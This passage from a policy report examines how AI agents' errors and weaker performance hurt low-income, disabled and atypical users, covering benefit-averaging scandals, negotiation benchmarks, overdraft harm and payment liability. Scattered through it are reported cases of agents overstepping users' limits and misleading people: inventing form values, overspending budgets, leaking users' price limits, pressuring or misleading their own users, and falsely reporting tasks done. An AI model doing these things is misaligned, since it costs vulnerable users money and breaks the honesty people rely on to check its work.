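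Irregular earnings were normal among the people the scheme assessed. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed government data for the inquiry and found that almost no recipient with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many also received benefits for only part of the year. Averaging was a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, he writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The Royal Commissioner's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

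The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made many fraud findings with no human involvement. An early state review of some of these cases found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The full review gave a slightly lower figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million. The lower reversal rate for investigated cases suggests that investigators prevented some errors, but the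 computer may also have sent them different kinds of cases.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud.

Averaging wages was a major cause of the errors. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers cases in which staff had played some part. In 72% of the 6,872 cases reversed by then, staff involvement had not stopped the agency from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as though they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits.

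### Thin credit files

A system can also fail people with atypical records by making less accurate predictions about them, even when it applies no false rule. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used data on 50 million people to measure how well a common US credit score, taken at the time of a mortgage application, predicted whether the person would later fail to repay a debt. By their main measure, the score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants. A noisier score leads lenders to reject more people who would have repaid.

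Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the files, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained about half of the gap in accuracy. They also tested whether the scoring formula suited the majority better. They trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight, but neither change made much difference, even with advanced machine learning. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half.

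When an agent fills in a loan application, a more capable model can't recover a repayment history that nobody recorded. It could still help by noticing that the applicant's credit file has little in it and offering the lender rent receipts or bank statements, if the lender accepts them.

### What carries over to agents

The main reason to expect agents to do better than fixed rules is that they can ask about exceptions. An agent checking the fortnightly earnings in the Robodebt example could request payslips before concluding that anything was wrong. The Michigan reviews give this some support, since in 15% of the interim reversals the agency had contacted the person and learned something new. But asking helps only if somebody answers, and the agency often had trouble getting employers to provide a weekly breakdown of wages.

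An agent could also repeat the mistake and make it harder to see. Suppose the same worker asks an agent to apply for a rent subsidy, and the form has one compulsory box for monthly income. The agent divides $13,000 by 12 and enters $1,083, which she never earned in any month. On another day it might enter $2,000, based on her latest payslips. Either way, the housing office sees an ordinary number and has no reason to ask about it.

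Robodebt and MiDAS at least applied a method that investigators could find and describe. Once investigators understood the averaging, they knew which other cases to check. If agents make up a different answer each time, the errors may look like unrelated mistakes by individual applicants. This is a prediction, since none of the tests described here tracked an invented value through to a benefit or loan decision.

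Changing the forms would help both agents and people. The U.S. Web Design System's *Name*, a guide for US government websites, tells designers not to require an entry in every name field. It suggests asking users to confirm an empty field, which would let an agent truthfully leave the surname blank for someone who has none.

Developers can also check a form just before the agent sends it. Cheong and colleagues built a check that removes private information the task doesn't need. It prevented more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without further reducing the success rate. A similar check could flag any value that came from neither the user nor her records, though they did not test it for this. It would catch "Suharti Unknown", but Suharti still couldn't register online until the clinic accepted a form without a surname.

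## Small budgets, weaker agents and the cost of a mistake

Having little money could make agents' errors worse in three ways. An agent may exceed a tight budget more often than a generous one, people who pay less may get a weaker agent, and the same loss does more damage in a household without savings. There is experimental evidence on the first two. The damage from a loss depends mainly on what other expenses the household has to cover from the same bank account.

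### Haggling on five budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of agents negotiate prices for 50 real electronics products, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget, and the seller's were never to go below cost. The two took turns for up to 30 rounds, while a separate model recorded each price and judged whether the buyer had accepted. Nine models played both roles.

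For each product, the researchers repeated the negotiation with five budgets. The table applies their formulas to an invented product that retails for $1,000 and costs the seller $700.

| Budget level | Formula | Budget | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 |
| Retail | Retail price | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 | $700 to $850 |
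| Wholesale | Wholesale cost | $700 | Exactly $700 |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale cost | $560 | None |

The rate of deals above budget ranged from 0.36% with GPT-4o-mini as the buyer to 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. All of these deals happened on the three tighter budgets, and none at the retail or high level. Weaker buyers on low budgets also tended to keep haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest price. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such agents pose serious risks to people in financial difficulty.

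Small budgets are easier to exceed, which explains part of this pattern. An agent that was equally careful with every buyer would still exceed them more often. A buyer with $1,200 for a $1,000 product goes over budget only by paying more than 20% above the list price. A buyer with $560 for the same product can't get a legitimate deal, so the agent has to walk away, and if it mistakenly buys, it overspends.

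The budgets also measure how much a buyer can spend relative to one product's price, not how poor the buyer is. A rich person who sets a strict limit on a sofa can have the same budget as a poor person who has no more to spend. To test whether agents are less careful with small sums, a researcher could set the budget at 90% of the price for both a $50 coat and a $5,000 sofa.

If people with little money shop close to their limit more often, they will still suffer more overspending, even from an agent that treats every budget alike.

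### Smaller discounts for people with more money

Buyers with larger budgets, however, got smaller average discounts from the retail price, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Their agents tended to accept the first price below their limit, although they were told to get the lowest price.

This is also partly arithmetic, because any deal within an $850 budget is at least 15% below a $1,000 retail price. But arithmetic doesn't explain why several models with the high budget paid more than the retail price. That often happened after the seller asked for the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match.

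All nine models are out of date, but a newer test found the same tendency to spend more for richer users. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to an invented user's profile or emails and asked for five recommendations from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for identical requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, $198 for a flight between Denver and Chicago.

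Compared with recommendations made without personal information, flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to low-income users cost $51 less. Some wealthy users might welcome a better seat, but the results are harder to defend when the user asked for the cheapest flight. For those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

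Giving the agent a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford, and that a dollar limit leaves less room for that.

Cheaper recommendations aren't always better for users. In the insurance tasks, wealthier users tended to get plans with more comprehensive cover and a lower deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). A poorer user could therefore save on the monthly premium but later face a bill they can't pay. However, insurance recommendations for low-income users averaged only $14 a month less than those made without personal information, and this difference could be due to chance.

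### Spending limits in newer agents

Newer agents still miss budgets fairly often. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each with and without extra reasoning before its answer, on 291 shopping tasks, such as putting together a group meal or the parts for a computer. The final price fitted the budget in 53.6% to 87.3% of tasks, depending on the model and setting. Not all the misses were overspending, because some budgets were a range or an approximate target, which an agent could also miss by spending too little.

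The test shows one way an agent can waste a small budget. Every task came with five or six coupons, and the researchers based the budget on what a suitable basket would cost with the best allowed combination of them. An agent that picks the right products but the wrong coupons can therefore exceed the budget. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the best combination in 94.2% of tasks and met the budget in 86.3%. Without it, the figures were 39.2% and 61.9%.

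In negotiations, agents more often reveal the user's limit than break it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open models negotiate for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Depending on the model, the agent agreed to terms worse than the person's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but revealed that limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. In one example, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain if the offer was below $145, and the provider offered $145.

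When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence revealing its limit, it lost everything it would otherwise have gained beyond that limit. Liu programmed the other side to exploit every such slip, so the loss is probably larger than it would be against most of today's agents. Its size still matters for people with little room to bargain.

Developers can probably prevent most overspending. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer agent sometimes offered more than its budget, but the rate fell to zero once training penalised it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the trained seller agent never sold below cost, while the error rate for untrained frontier models reached 38.3%.

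A limit enforced outside the model is simpler still. A prepaid card with $560 on it will decline a $700 payment whatever the agent has agreed to. Liu tested a software check on binding actions with one model. The check removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it could not stop the agent from revealing the limit in a message.

None of these newer tests compares tight budgets with loose ones, so it remains unclear whether today's agents still break small budgets more often.

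### What a dearer agent buys

Sharp and colleagues identify three differences between users, in the availability, quality and quantity of their agents. Quality includes an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and usual behaviour. For example, one shopper may have no agent, another may have an agent that overlooks a coupon, and a third may send ten good agents to ten shops. These advantages can compound because a person who can afford many agents can often afford better ones too.

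OpenAI's December price cut lowered the cost of a year of its Dots agents from $1,200 to $240. This makes agents available to more people, but $240 is still a lot for someone who is behind on the rent. A provider can also keep stronger models or heavier use for its more expensive plans. Sharp and colleagues expect such differences in quality and quantity because running an agent costs more as tasks get more complex.

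How much a weaker agent harms its user depends on the task. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested models in simulated economic tasks, one of which capped the size of a position. In one version of that task, GPT-5.4 broke the cap in 2% of the runs in which it acted, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 92%. Neither model broke the cap in the other two versions.

Paying for more computation doesn't always help either. In the coupon test, extra reasoning made GPT-5.5 much better at keeping to a budget, but Qwen3.6-27B met 74.6% of budgets without it and only 63.2% with it. The most capable models in the flight test were also no less influenced by their users' wealth. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, recommended flights that were only $13 more expensive when the user was wealthy, compared with $107 for the full GPT-5.

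### A real market with unequal agents

The clearest evidence on weaker agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how the agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without asking their users for approval.

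Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the runs differed. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody lost money because of a Haiku agent.

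In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

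Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the employees' own bargaining skills can't explain the gap in the number of deals. The price estimates are a little less secure because they cover only completed sales, and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones. The study shows how a weaker agent affects its user, but not whether poorer people get weaker agents, since all the participants worked for the same company and had the same budget.

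Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Before the survey they saw their results from all four runs, which is more than a customer in a real market would see. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome of the Opus run and 11 that of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

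Telling the agent to bargain harder did not make up for a weaker model. People who gave aggressive instructions did not sell significantly more, pay significantly less, or get significantly higher prices once their higher asking prices were taken into account. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them, and the researchers then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their users liked to read, which better bargaining can't fix.

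#### Shoppers and sellers

A weak agent may cost a seller more than a shopper. When Zhu and colleagues matched weak buyer agents with a strong seller agent, the buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak seller agents facing a strong buyer earned 7% to 14% less. If this holds in general, someone living on second-hand sales or odd jobs has more to lose from a weak agent than someone using one to buy a fridge.

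Project Deal found almost equal losses on both sides, perhaps because used belongings have no list price to limit what a buyer pays. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain. GPT-5.2 conceded 35.2% of the total gain from trade when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini conceded 52.3% when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger side therefore still has an advantage with newer models, although bargaining between firms may not resemble a consumer's.

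#### Making up for a weak agent

Users can recover some of the loss by staying involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the same negotiations with and without a simulated user the agent could consult. The user's involvement raised the payout by an average of 13.7% across eight models. About half of this gain came from the conversation before the negotiation began. A user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" did not raise the payout.

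Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited much more from user involvement (19.0%) than the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did (1.7%, which could be chance). With only two models compared, this is weak evidence that a user's attention can substitute for a better agent. Users would also be spending time instead of money, and a person with two jobs may not have that time. The simulated user ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which probably states preferences more clearly than most people do. Involvement also had a drawback, since agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games.

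### The case that agents equalise

The same agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues point out that falling costs may put a "good enough" agent within almost everyone's reach, and that extra capability adds little on many tasks. Reminding someone to cancel a free trial, for example, doesn't require the best model. Agents could also compare prices, detect misleading offers, fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits. This kind of paperwork disproportionately harms people on low incomes, so even a mediocre agent could help them more than an excellent one would help someone who already has an accountant.

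How much a weaker agent harms its user depends on what the other side does. Sharp and colleagues also warn that public services could adapt to the most capable agents and become harder for everyone else to use. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work in a market like Project Deal, where people trade with one another, but they would do little for a tenant whose only possible landlord is a company with a powerful agent.

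The comparison should also include what people would do without an agent. A shy person who always pays the asking price could be better off with Haiku than alone, even if Opus would have saved them another $2.45.

### Is a worse bargain an error?

Whether a bad deal counts as a failure depends on what the user asked for. An agent told to spend at most $560 fails if it spends $600, and an agent asked for the cheapest flight fails if it books a $601 ticket when a $91 one is available. But an agent asked to sell a bike for at least $30 has done what the user asked if it gets $38, even if a better agent would have got $65.

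An agent told to "get me the best price you can" is harder to judge, because nobody knows the best possible price. One useful test is whether it made an identifiable mistake, such as telling the other side its user's limit, even if the final price is acceptable. In Project Deal, a Haiku agent made no clear mistake but was worse at selling than an Opus agent. The Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35, while the Opus agent asked $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed.

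It seems best to leave such cases out of the failure rate, since including them would make every agent except the best one a failure. But excluding them from a measure of harm would understate users' losses. Someone who makes 20 purchases a year through the weaker agent and overpays by $2.45 each time loses $49, even if every task succeeds. Researchers could separately report the average difference in what users of different agents pay for the same item.

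### One mistaken $200 payment in two households

Suppose an agent sends $200 to the wrong person on a Monday. The user has a $90 car insurance payment due on Wednesday and a $45 phone bill due on Friday, and won't be paid until the following week. The bank covers payments when the account is empty but charges $35 each time. These figures are invented, and bank charges vary.

| | Household with savings | Household without savings |
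|---|---|---|
| Balance before the error | $3,000 | $260 |
| After the mistaken payment | $2,800 | $60 |
| After the car insurance and any fee | $2,710 | −$65 |
| After the phone bill and any fee | $2,665 | −$145 |
| Final loss if the $200 comes back after payday | $0 | $70 |
| Final loss if it never comes back | $200 | $270 |

Without the error, the second household would have paid both bills and had $125 left. Even after a full refund, it is $70 poorer because it paid two overdraft fees, while the household with savings paid none. If the bank had refused the payments instead, the second household would have avoided the fees but might have lost its car insurance.

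Even equal losses in dollars would not be equally painful. A simple way to express this is logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics under which losing a given share of one's spending hurts equally at every income:

harm = ln(spending before the loss) − ln(spending after the loss)

If harm is measured as the drop in the logarithm of monthly spending, a household that spends $2,000 a month and loses $200 suffers a harm of ln(2,000) − ln(1,800), or about 0.105. For a household that spends $10,000, the figure is about 0.020, so the same loss hurts the first household about five times as much. The exact ratio depends on the logarithmic assumption. It also leaves out savings, which would widen the gap by letting the richer household spread the loss over many months.

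Richer people may still lose more in dollars, because they are likely to let agents handle larger payments. An agent that books the wrong $5,000 holiday causes a bigger loss than one that misdirects a $200 payment. Measuring harm by total dollars lost could therefore make it seem that agents' errors mainly harm the well-off, even if the errors that leave someone short of food or rent mostly affect poorer people.

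Many American households have little room for such an error. *Many Americans Are Struggling to Afford Basic Necessities* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that 44% of Americans had struggled to afford at least one basic necessity over the previous year, and that people on lower incomes were the worst affected. *Consumers' financial vulnerability hits record high* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit, classes 17% of households as financially vulnerable, the highest share since at least 2018. Late loan payments rose from 12.2% to 19.6% in the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, according to *The Federal Reserve Counted America's Wealth and Found a Fifth of Families* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

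The best-known measure is the Federal Reserve's annual question about how people would pay for a $400 emergency. PYMNTS's *The Fed's $400 Emergency Test Is Showing Its Age* (2026) argues that the amount is too low, since real emergencies cost about $1,850. $400 may be closer to the size of a typical agent error. But the question concerns an expense that people know about and can plan for, perhaps by delaying another bill. A mistaken payment can empty an account before its owner notices, which is especially risky for someone who can't be sure when their next wages will come.

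An agent could reduce this risk by checking the balance and upcoming bills before it pays, and asking the user for approval if the payment would leave too little to cover those bills. The approval threshold would have to depend on the account, because a fixed threshold of $500 would protect a household with $3,000 but let a $200 payment through for a household with $260.

The household with savings also has more time to notice the error before it loses money. If both households spot it on Thursday and get the money back two weeks later, the one with savings will have lost nothing, but the other will have paid two overdraft fees, one on Wednesday before it noticed the error and one on Friday while it waited for the refund.

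## Who notices an error and who gets it put right

The two households in the last example both spotted the mistaken payment on Thursday, but many users would find out much later or never. To catch an agent's error, a person has to see the result, know what it should have been, and still have time to act.

Users often don't notice an error even when they see the result. Participants in Project Deal saw the prices their agents had agreed to, but those represented by the weaker model hardly noticed that they had got worse deals. Someone who has claimed housing benefit for years will probably notice a payment that is too low, while a first-time claimant has nothing to compare it with.

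Even people who know exactly what they wanted can run out of time to correct an error. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act faster than people can intervene. How much this matters depends on the task. A shop can correct a delivery address until the van leaves, but a bank transfer may reach the wrong person within seconds.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

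Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a $90 car insurance bill and a $45 phone bill. If it pays the insurer $900, she will probably see the payment in an alert from her bank or the next time she checks her balance. If it pays the insurance correctly but leaves out the phone bill, she gets no alert. The only sign is a payment missing from a list, and to notice it she has to remember that there should have been two.

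If the agent also tells her that it paid both bills, she has less reason to check. She may not find out that the phone bill went unpaid until the company cuts off her service. If the agent had failed to renew a benefit instead, the deadline for an appeal might have passed by the time she noticed.

Some omissions are easy to spot. Someone who orders dinner through an agent knows within an hour or so if it hasn't come. Omissions are harder to notice when the user expects nothing visible to happen, as when cancelling a subscription, or when the result is weeks away.

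A message from the phone company would be better evidence than the agent's own report. Advani found that agents rarely made false claims to customers who could check the outcome themselves, which also suggests this.

### Medicine labels and tax forms

The American Foundation for the Blind, a US nonprofit, has the best figures on who is harmed by AI errors that users can't easily check. Its 2025 survey covered 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled adults. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read printed text aloud. These tools don't take actions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about agents.

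| Users of AI descriptions | Number | Said an error had hurt them | Used the tools daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low-vision | 290 | 61 (21%) | 51% |
| Sighted | 332 | 29 (9%) | 9% |

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more because they can't check a description by looking, and because some use the tools for riskier tasks, such as reading medical or financial documents. Both explanations are plausible, but frequency of use could account for the whole gap. The survey asked whether a mistake had ever hurt the person, and someone who uses a tool every day has many more chances to encounter a harmful mistake.

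One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication. The tool's answer was "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", which was obviously wrong. Another participant used AI to help fill out tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking the information with someone else.

A survey can collect only the errors that people know about, so it is not surprising that both people caught the error. If the tool had said to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice, the first participant might never have questioned it. The 21% therefore probably understates the harm, and the figure for sighted users may be more accurate because they can check more easily.

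Disabled users also rated the descriptions more accurate than non-disabled users did, but rated AI captions less accurate. The foundation's main report, *The AI Quagmire* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2026), takes this to mean that disabled people notice errors more easily in captions than in descriptions. That may be right, since a garbled caption often makes no sense. But only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users in Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis were deaf or hard of hearing, so the ratings are weak evidence of what deaf people notice.

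The main report also covers voice assistants, which do take actions. One sent profanity to a user's colleague after mishearing a dictated text message, and others phoned ex-partners or the emergency services. Some didn't tell blind users aloud what a command had done. In the survey, 121 disabled and 76 non-disabled people described harm from an assistant's mistakes, about 11% of each group. The similar percentages don't show that the risk was equal, because the two groups may have used voice assistants at different rates.

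### Complaint, proof and refund

A user who finds an error usually has to complain, show what she asked for and wait for a decision, which she may have to appeal. Users can drop out at any of these steps.

The people whom agents misunderstand most may also find it hardest to prove that an agent made a mistake. A customer who wrote "Send both orders to my sister" can point to that sentence, but one who only hinted that she would be away for the month has no explicit instruction to show. With a voice agent, the record may also be wrong. If the transcription model transcribes "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty", the saved transcript makes it look as though the agent did exactly what the caller asked. A recording of the call would settle the matter, but only the company has it.

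Complaining also takes time, and more of it for someone who needs an interpreter or has to work through a badly labelled form with a screen reader. Refunds can therefore widen a gap between groups that lost the same amount to begin with:

average loss after refunds = loss × (1 − share who complain × share of complaints that succeed)

For example, suppose each error costs $100. One group complains about 60% of errors and wins 80% of those complaints, so its average loss per error falls to $52. Another group complains about 30% and wins half, so its average loss is $85. These figures are invented. None of the research described here measures how often users complain about agents' errors, or how often they win, by income, language or disability.

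The Michigan fraud cases show that errors can be common even when nobody complains. The state reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. An accusation of fraud is a much stronger reason to appeal than a misdirected parcel. A company that judges its agent by the number of complaints could therefore miss most of the harm, though the Michigan figures don't show which groups didn't appeal.

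Disabled people may need to appeal more often. In the foundation's survey, 27.7% of them reported that an insurer or doctor had refused them care or coverage in the previous two years, compared with 10.8% of non-disabled people. Some of this difference probably reflects greater need for care, and the survey doesn't link the refusals to agents.

### Who bears the loss when an agent pays

US law limits what a customer can lose when a thief uses her account. The cap is typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other transfers, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The cap applies only to unauthorised payments, and a payment by the customer's own agent usually counts as authorised.

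The rule for debit cards and bank transfers predates AI agents. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, applies the same rule to AI agents and describes liability between customers and banks as largely settled.

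The regulation does not clearly cover every AI agent, because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The company that runs an agent is an organisation, which probably brings most commercial agents under the rule, but an agent that someone runs on their own laptop fits less well. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a firm writing for banks, worries that banks could end up paying, because the law also makes them responsible for "errors", including an incorrect transfer. A bank would presumably reply that it carried out the instruction it received.

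Credit cards give customers more protection. Goodwin explains that a customer can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

| Agent's error | Payment method | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sends $200 to the wrong person | Bank transfer | The customer |
| Buys the wrong goods | Debit card | The customer, unless the shop takes them back |
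| Buys the wrong goods | Credit card | The shop, if the customer wins a dispute |

The same error can therefore cost more to someone who can't get a credit card, perhaps because they have little credit history. Merchants are unequally protected too. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent's provider, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

Banks have meanwhile tried to avoid the risk. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was also blocking agents, and that Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that in November 2026, large US banks told customers they would be responsible if an agent made a mistake or was hacked. California is now examining whether such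 terms are unfair, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

#### A claim against the agent's provider

The law is much less clear about whether the customer can recover her money from the agent's provider. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within all the limits the user set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that any usable ticket has to allow enough time, and the provider could answer that she never mentioned it. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

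A New York enforcement attorney argued that providers should pay when their agents exceed instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The main argument is that the provider can see both the instruction and what the agent did with it, while the bank may see only the payment. The provider can also fix the fault for everyone. But some customers will blame the agent for purchases they merely regret, a risk that Goodwin raises for merchants. A provider that had to refund them all might raise its prices or refuse the users whose requests its agent most often gets wrong.

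#### European payments

The EU has no specific rules for payments made by AI agents, so its general payment services directive, PSD2, applies. It normally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, and a record that someone used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she agreed. This seems to give her a better starting position than in the US. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the particular payee, amount and time. Ashurst, another law firm, considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds or misreads its mandate.

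Liability is less open to dispute when the agent makes the common mistake of entering the wrong account number. Under PSD2, the payment counts as correctly executed because the bank used the number it received. The bank must try to get the money back but doesn't have to cover the loss.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, whose final text negotiators settled in April 2026, will give victims of impersonation fraud a right to a refund, according to PwC Legal (2026). That right won't help a customer whose agent picks the wrong payee. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that an impostor has deceived, and RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* warns that fraudsters may now need to fool only the agent. William Fry, an Irish law firm, explains that payment firms will also have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if the consumer chooses it,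 which could matter most to people who can't afford a lawyer.

### Unequal performance that nobody intended

Suppose a shop's agent fails speakers of African American Vernacular English more often than other customers, without the shop intending it. US lawyers call this disparate impact. In employment and housing, a claimant can win without proving intent by showing that a practice harms a protected group more than others and that the defendant can't justify it. But the federal law against race discrimination in contracts, which covers ordinary purchases, requires proof of intent, so the shop's customers would probably have no federal claim.

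The job applicant whose certificate an agent overlooked is in a better position only if she can show that such omissions disproportionately affect a protected group, and one person rarely has the data to show that.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing these cases. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens have no right to sue under rules of this type, but they can still sue under the employment and housing statutes, which an executive order can't repeal.

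Disability law depends less on comparing groups. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers, within reasonable limits. A blind customer could complain that an agent's order summary doesn't work with her screen reader without proving that sighted people get better results. But courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online.

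The European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops, consumer banking and several other services since June 2025. It requires, among other things, that disabled people can perceive and operate the service. This would help with an unlabelled "Approve" button, but the Act sets no limit on how often an agent may fail. An agent with an accessible screen could still misunderstand a person with slurred speech on every call.

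The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating performance. Its duties for high-risk systems include examining data for bias. These systems include those that screen job applicants, but probably not those used for ordinary shopping. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Medsker and Virmani criticise the delay and the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case.

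### What a confirmation prompt can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to make the agent ask before it acts. A prompt such as "Send $200 to J. Smith, account ending 4471?" gives the user a chance to stop a mistake before the money is sent. Goodwin recommends such checks for unusual merchants and amounts, and Bank of America wants human approval for the same reason.

A confirmation prompt works only if the user can judge what it shows. An experienced traveller who sees a one-hour connection may reject the flight, while someone booking their first trip abroad may not know they have to collect their bags between flights. The prompt can also repeat the misunderstanding it should expose. If an agent misreads a Chinese request to cancel one meeting as a request to cancel them all, its prompt may be as ambiguous as the request. Listing the meetings by name and time would avoid this.

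Even a perfect approval prompt misses some errors. It covers only the actions the agent intends to take, so it leaves out a phone bill the agent has overlooked. Approval also doesn't prevent the agent from later falsely reporting that it finished the task. To catch these errors, the agent could list every part of the original request beside what it has done, with a receipt from the company concerned. Users would still have to read the list, and they may stop reading if the agent asks too often.

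Approval prompts can also shift blame to the user. Goodwin lists approval checks among the ways providers and merchants can strengthen their defence, and advises them to keep a record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised. The first-time traveller could argue that she never agreed to an unusable connection, but once she presses "Approve", the provider can show that she saw the times and accepted them. If she didn't understand the screen, the prompt has weakened her claim without preventing the error.

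This is a reason to change what an approval proves rather than to abandon prompts. Goodwin itself advises that a checkbox or voice prompt alone is not a sufficient record. A fairer rule would count an approval against the user only if the prompt stated the important details in a language and format she could use. The provider would then have a reason to test its prompts with blind people, sign language users and people who read little English, because it couldn't defend itself with an approval of a prompt the user couldn't understand.

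## Whether the same people are failed again and again

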